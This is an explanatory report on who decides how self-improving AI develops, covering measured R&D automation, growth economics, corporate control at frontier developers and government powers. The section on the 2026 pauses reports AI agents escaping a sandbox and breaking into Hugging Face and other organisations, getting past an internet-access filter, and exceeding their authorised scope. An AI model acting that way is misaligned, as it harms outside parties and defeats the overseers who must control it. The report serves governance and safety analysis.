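# Who decides how a self-improving AI system develops: institutional options

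## Self-improving AI and the decisions that set its course

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For most of the time since, this was a thought experiment because people did all the research, but as of late 2026 AI systems do some of it.

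The research happens inside a small number of companies, called frontier developers, that train some of the most capable AI models in existence. Its main physical input is compute, the computing capacity on which a developer trains, tests and runs its models. Engineers measure the compute used in training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model. It produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Developers usually use a new model inside the company before releasing it to the public, and they may never release it. Automated AI research takes place during this internal use, which is called internal deployment.

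Someone decides how much compute automated AI research gets, what it aims at and when it stops. How much it matters who decides depends on how far the automation has gone and how fast it can go.

### Three degrees of automation

Writers disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a July research note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed how the term is used. Some people use it whenever a model's abilities feed back into making models. Others use it only when the feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, or when no human takes part.

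For the question of who decides, it helps more to ask what people still do. There are three cases.

- AI assists researchers. A person picks the problem and designs the experiment; the model writes code, runs tests and drafts the analysis.
- AI does most of the research under human direction. A person sets the goal and judges the result, and the system works out everything in between.
- AI builds its successor unaided, from choosing the research problem to training the finished model.

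In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that improves itself unaided, and say that the company has not reached that point yet. They also describe an April 2026 experiment that shows, on a small scale, AI doing research under human direction. Anthropic gave a group of agents running on Claude, its AI model, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

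People can gradually stop directing an AI system's development without anyone deciding that they should. Favaro and Clark report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers who cannot keep up with what the system produces still have formal authority over it, but less actual control.

### What the developers measure

The most detailed figures come from an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which measures how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that split AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26%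 of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The median researcher at OpenAI used almost no AI by cost in February and about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). OpenAI's next target, set for March 2028, is an AI system that can advance deep learning research.

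Both companies took these measurements themselves. Anthropic concedes, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. Anthropic's engineers also merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report in February, METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence in this field depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

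Staff from one outside group, METR, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and counting models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

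That is the best external evidence available, but other outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is fair, but it also means that the public learns least about the most important mechanism.

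### When the loop feeds itself

AI can help a company double its pace of progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. METR's doubling applies to a company that could add both along the way.

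The economists start from a standard model of innovation. Let A be the level of software, meaning the efficiency of the algorithms: if A doubles, a developer needs half the training compute to reach the same capability. Let L be research effort. The amount by which A improves in a given period is then

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to effort. Doubling effort doubles progress if λ = 1 but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If L is a fixed number of people, growth fades, so the company has to keep hiring to maintain the same pace.

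Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that doubling the quality of the software doubles the research done on the same chips. Effort L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, and later if λ is smaller.

This example assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Six months is within the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress, which run from about threefold to tenfold a year, or one doubling every three and a half to eight months. With λ = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. With λ = 0.8, each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, so the next doubling takes 15% longer.

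| Doubling of A | Months, λ = 1.2 | Months, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 20.9 |
| All ten together | 35 | 121 |

A modest difference in one parameter accounts for the gap between three years and ten. In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so fast that A becomes infinite after about 46 months. No real system does this, so something outside the equation must slow the growth before then.

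Nobody has measured λ and β separately for AI research, but their ratio can be estimated from past data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, which puts λ/β at about 1, right at the threshold. Whether the loop sustains itself then depends on whether research effort rises in step with A. To test this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff estimated that a model from the same period made them four times as productive. This implies a gain of about 9% per point, and the true figure is likely lower because the staff probably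 overestimated how much the model helped them. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger, and that they cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their calibration is very rough, as they admit, and its inputs have already changed. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI. By the same arithmetic, that gain reaches 15% per point only if the model scores no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or two points above Opus 4.8. The newest internal models presumably score higher, so the loop is probably still below the 15% threshold. But the margin is small, and the twelvefold figure rests on self-reports about a model that Anthropic has not released.

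The model's weakest assumption is that better software yields proportionally more research. An idea for a better training method is worth little until someone trains a model with it, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In the extreme case, every result needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of experiment. A company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips has more ideas waiting to be tested but gets no more results. L stops rising with A, and at β = 1 each doubling takes twice as long as the one before: six months, then twelve, then twenty-four.

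It is unclear how close AI research is to that extreme. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, and it was inconclusive. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) raise a separate worry that AI agents make the easiest improvements first and the gains then fade. However, METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic, though thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Hardware also does not stay fixed in practice, since better models earn money that buys more chips.

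Institutions often take years to make rules. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. An international technical standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Over 39 months, software efficiency would double thirteen times in the accelerating case above, an eight-thousandfold gain, and fewer than five times in the slowing case. Verification, the means by which one party can check that another keeps an agreement, has taken even longer to develop. Favaro and Clark point out that arms-control regimes took decades to build. By the time a legislature writes a technical limit into law, developers may therefore have long since abandoned the system it regulates. The legislature can more easily settle in advance who decides and by what procedure.

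### The six decisions

"Control of AI development" is too vague to assign to anyone, but it breaks down into six decisions that different people can make.

1. How compute is distributed between actors. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers undo part of that decision. A report by Isabel Juniewicz, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
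2. How a developer divides its own compute. In one week of July 2026 Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI R&D compute to safety work. Globaia reports that the company dropped a planned outside check of this split before METR reached any conclusions on it.
3. What direction the research takes and what goals the successor gets. In Anthropic's April experiment, people made this decision when they chose the problem and wrote the rubric. When a developer trains a successor, whoever writes the equivalent of that rubric settles which behaviour training rewards.
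4. When training runs start and stop. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks from November. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced this in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces.
5. Who may use a finished model, inside the company and outside it. Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier away from research on future models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work.
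6. Who changes the rules. The 14 days are Anthropic's own number, and Anthropic can alter it. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would move that power to a legislature.

The decisions depend on each other. An executive who controls how compute is divided can block a training run by giving it no chips, even without formal power over training runs. Whoever can change the rules can eventually take back control of the other five decisions.

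### Where authority sits, and how it decides

A single controller is one body with final authority over all six decisions for the most capable systems. No such body exists today. Control is fragmented, with companies, governments and standards bodies each making some of the decisions.

Concentration of control is the degree to which a few people can make the six decisions without anyone being able to stop them. It can be high even when control is split among several developers, if each has a chief executive whom nobody can overrule.

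A collective decision mechanism is a fixed procedure, such as a majority vote, that turns the judgments or interests of many parties into one decision. The term describes how a body reaches its decisions, regardless of how much authority it has, so it is compatible with either arrangement. An international agency with final authority over all six decisions would be a single controller, and it might decide by a two-thirds vote of its member states. If one director ran the same agency, it would still be a single controller but would have no collective mechanism. Rival companies could vote together on when large training runs start and each make the other five decisions separately.

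### The test case

Suppose a developer's AI system already does most of the company's research. It requests half the company's compute for three months to train a successor. The evaluators who examine the plan disagree on whether it is safe.

The request involves decisions about how to divide compute, what goals the successor should have and whether to start a run, and approval would soon raise the question of internal use. Half the compute is a lot for one run, if final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and it would leave less for other research, including safety work. But in the accelerating case of the growth model, the sixth doubling takes three months, so a three-month delay at that stage would mean losing a whole doubling, and a rival may not wait. The people who must judge the request also depend on the system that made it, because it did most of the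 research they would use to decide.

Disagreement among evaluators is the realistic part of the case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic both had access to the private data. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety framework, the published rules on what a developer will do when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for its newest release,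 Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, and called the judgment uncertain. More testing might narrow such differences, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus even on which signals should trigger a pause.

Someone therefore has to decide before the evaluators agree. A workable arrangement must specify who decides, what evidence they may demand, how long they have, and whether the run starts or waits if they miss the deadline. If no rule covers these points, whoever controls the company's compute decides.

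## How AI companies decide, and who can overrule them

If a research lead requested half of a company's compute for a run, the executives who allocate compute would weigh the request against other uses, and the chief executive would settle whatever they could not agree on. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual corporate arrangement, in which the board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. The people who elect the board, normally the shareholders, rank above it.

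Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the lower levels in an October 2025 interview. The senior leadership, including chief executive Sam Altman, splits compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share among projects. Those two probably could not grant half of all compute, so at OpenAI the test case would go to the senior leadership. Brockman did not describe any step that would send it to the board.

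The higher levels can overrule the lower ones, but they act more slowly and know less. Directors, most of whom have other jobs, can order the company to stop a run if someone tells them about it. The people who elect the directors usually cannot give that order and can only replace the directors and wait for the new ones to act.

### How companies divide their compute

AI developers divide their chips among building new capabilities, safety research and serving paying customers, and they disclose only fragments of the split. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development (R&D) and $2 billion on running models for users. The 6% that Anthropic gave to safety in one week of July 2026 was a share of its R&D compute, so safety's share of all its compute was smaller. Safety figures also depend on what a company counts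 as safety, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing capacity, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, a training run that used half the company's compute for three months would cost nearly $9 billion. The company would owe most of that money even if the run didn't go ahead, so an executive who refused the run would have to find another use for the chips.

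In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to use it over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

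The terms of the pledge made it hard to enforce. Because it referred to the compute secured by July 2023, it covered a shrinking share of the company's total as that total grew. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total two years later. According to Fortune's sources, nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. No outsider had a right to see the figures. A team leader who did not get the chips could only complain or resign, and Leike did both.

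### OpenAI's nonprofit

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together without him. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to this episode.

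OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove those directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds several conditions.

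- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the corporation's safety and security actions. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every meeting of the corporation's board.
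- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

These conditions clearly cover releases, but it is unclear whether they cover training runs. The committee reviews safety practices in "model development and deployment", so starting a run might count as a safety action that needs its approval. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither its reading of the phrase nor the contract that creates the approval right. The outcome of the test case depends on this reading, because if the right does not extend to training, the committee may be unable to act until the successor exists, and the company could be using it internally by then.

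Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But delaying a release is a smaller step than refusing the company's main research project. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sits on the corporation's board, so in a dispute between the two boards, most of them would have to overrule themselves. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and had not done so as of September. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to oversee the corporation.

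### Anthropic's trust and its founders

At Anthropic, the power to elect directors is split between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it elected one of five directors and was due to elect a majority later. It now elects four of seven. The trustees do not run the company or set its strategy. They cannot dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can elect and remove the directors who can. If the other three directors backed him, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree to dismiss him.

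Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave its founders extra votes, which the company's leaders had not had before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A single "Class F" share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei needs the support of three of the other six. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins,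 after which the company takes the share back.

The trust's position is less secure than four seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the listing prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. According to the text in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version of the company's charter let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust, and one route required 85% of the votes. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees would act on AI safety in particular. The four trustees serving in October had backgrounds in global health, security policy, central banking and physics.

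The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. In the test case, the board could refuse the run by a simple majority. The trustees could do so only by replacing directors, which they might not manage before a three-month run ends.

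### Founders who hold the votes

Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind have no equivalent of the trust or the nonprofit. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and holds about 60% of its votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai answers to a board, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have roughly half the votes that elect it. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a separate legal structure that would limit the parent company's control of powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended talks about it.

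| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The corporation's board; the nonprofit can replace that board | Altman or the board; the nonprofit's safety committee, if its approval right covers training |
| Anthropic | The board, four of whose seven members the trust elects | Amodei or the board |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect | Zuckerberg |
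| xAI | SpaceX's board, which Musk's votes elect | Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai, for Hassabis; Alphabet's board, for Pichai | Hassabis, Pichai or Alphabet's board |

Control is most concentrated at Meta and xAI, where the person who would approve the run also chooses the directors who could overrule him. Alphabet has more people who can say no, but unlike OpenAI's directors, none of them has a duty to put safety ahead of profit.

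Stock-market listings have not given outsiders a say in these decisions. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and insiders kept a majority of the votes in both companies. Such arrangements are common, with 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 having more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. They are also an obstacle to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to spread control of AI through open investment, because outside investors get a share of the profits but no control. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive the listing.

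Listing on a stock exchange forces a company to disclose more. Anthropic published its voting rules and compute commitments because securities law required it to, and false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Public shareholders can also sell their shares, which lowers the value of the stock that employees receive as pay. That pressure may discourage a pause in AI development as easily as encourage one.

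### Promises a company can rewrite

AI companies write the safety frameworks they must follow, and can rewrite them. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

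Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. This is a serious argument, and a pause by one company may make nobody safer. But frontier developers usually have a rival close behind them, so a promise that lapses in that situation will rarely bind. Anthropic's board also needed nobody else's consent to make the change, because the earlier policy let it approve amendments after consulting the trust.

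OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI left some of its safeguards to be written later. The framework commits the company to stop developing a model further once the model reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain fields, including cyberattack and AI research. OpenAI said it would add the safeguards for that level before any model reached it. In September 2026, it rated its GPT-6 Astra model critical for cyberattack. Not For Private Gain found that the framework still lacked those safeguards and that OpenAI was improvising them. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

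California now penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to comply with that law and with European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, this document omits the commitment to stop at the critical level and applies mostly to models that people outside the company use. The Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment, where automated AI research happens.

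On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not pace development on its own. Investors and the public therefore heard rather different things, though Anthropic has in fact delayed some work alone.

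### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the test and several chances to do so earlier, but they did not understand what they were seeing. According to Not For Private Gain, they linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible.

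OpenAI's first pause followed in August, in response to the attack and to early signs that Astra might reach the critical level. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

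A broader pause came in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. It gave no end date and said that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders could not be sure what had triggered the pause, because the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

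OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the release does not by itself prevent the company from using the model for research.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later decided to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks, which went further because it delayed the successor model.

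These pauses are the best evidence that developers will slow down voluntarily, even when it costs them money and rivals keep going. But most followed an incident the company could no longer ignore. In the test case, nothing has gone wrong yet and the evaluators disagree, so the developer is under less pressure to pause. None of the pauses with a stated length lasted as long as the three months the test-case run would take.

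The companies themselves decided to pause and judged when it was safe to restart. OpenAI has said that the nonprofit's safety committee oversees its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee had any part in the decisions before or after the attack. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved, but this doesn't establish whether training had stopped. Both AI companies have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. If those evaluators can see how the company uses its chips, they could check the next pause.

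### Whether directors can be liable

If directors let a dangerous run go ahead, shareholders might sue them. Most frontier developers are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings.

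Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that this duty already covers self-improving AI. It relies on *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. The court held that a board must make an effort to monitor risks central to the business. If all of a company's products come from a self-improving system, a failure of that system affects every one of them, so its safety is central to the business. A board that lets such a system rewrite itself without permanent logs, human approval or reports to the directors could therefore be in breach. Since 2023, Delaware courts have also applied the duty to corporate officers, so a head of research who hides warning signs from the board could be liable too.

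No court has accepted this argument yet. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just ordinary negligence, and must state specific facts that point to it before the case can proceed. Delaware's courts dismissed a claim of this kind against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised updates had let hackers into US federal agencies, because the shareholders had no such facts. Courts also leave boards a lot of freedom to choose how to monitor a risk.

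Suppose the directors in the test case read both sets of evaluations, discuss them for a day and approve the run. They have probably done their duty even if the run ends badly, because they had a reporting system and used it. Directors can be liable under the doctrine for avoiding finding out about a risk, but it does little about those who understand the risk and take it. The doctrine may not even apply here, because the Stanford argument covers only systems that improve themselves with limited human gating, and a board vote is a human gate.

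Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Many people could bring such a case against Anthropic's directors now that the company is listed, although the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not plainly irrational. Texas law governs SpaceX, which owns xAI, so Delaware's rules do not bind SpaceX's directors.

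Even a successful oversight claim comes after the harm. Shareholders bring it on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to outsiders harmed by the system.

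## What governments can decide today

Unlike shareholders, who have to wait for a loss before they sue, governments can forbid something in advance. In late 2026 they mainly use this power to decide where advanced chips go and which models reach customers. None of the EU, the United States, China or the UK has a law that lets officials forbid a training run inside a private company.

### Which of the six decisions governments can make

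Governments strongly influence who gets compute. The US government restricts chip exports, and the Chinese government has reportedly told large Chinese companies not to buy some of the chips that the US allows them to buy.

No government decides how a developer divides its own chips between products, safety work and new models. A US president could perhaps try, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before private ones. Joe Biden took a milder step in 2023, when he used the Act in an executive order that made developers report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025.

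China's government sets some of the goals that developers must build into their models. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to "uphold core socialist values". The US government has tried something similar through its purchasing, with a July 2025 order that requires federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. Both rules cover a model's answers to users, but not the goals that an AI system should give a successor it helps to train.

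Governments can learn that a large training run is coming, but they can't block it. California came closest to changing this in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Governments have the most power over the release of AI systems and the least over companies' internal use of them. They can also override a company's safety framework by passing a law. When a company makes a significant change to its framework, California only requires it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

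### The EU's power over models on the market

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must test these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

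Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

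In the test case, the Commission might hear about the run before it starts. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and companies usually plan a run of this size well ahead. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A successor that the company uses only for internal research may therefore fall outside the Act, and the company could argue that it owes no notice if it doesn't intend to sell the model. The Act does tell developers to assess risks that stem from "development", which supports a broader reading, but no court has ruled on the question. Even under that reading, the Commission couldn't use its strongest measure, a recall, on a model that was never released.

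### Laws in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

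Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 expressly covers internal deployment. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company sends the state a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. In the test case, a three-month run could start and finish between two summaries. Even if starting the run broke the company's framework, a $1 million penalty would be about 0.01% of the cost of half of Anthropic's compute for three months, which is nearly $9 billion.

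New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. New York has a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and its penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

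According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the recent state laws require transparency plans and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. An audit could show the state whether a company's account of itself is true, while California and New York rely largely on the company to report accurately.

### China and the United Kingdom

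In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Under a national standard, developers test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, many of them about political content and discrimination. If a company breaks the rules, regulators can suspend the service and impose fines under other laws.

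China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover automated AI research inside a company. The state probably has more power than the written rules show, because officials can give a company instructions without publishing them. Outsiders can't tell how often officials do this or whether they have ever stopped a training run.

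The UK has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot compel a developer to hand one over. Institute staff helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before release.

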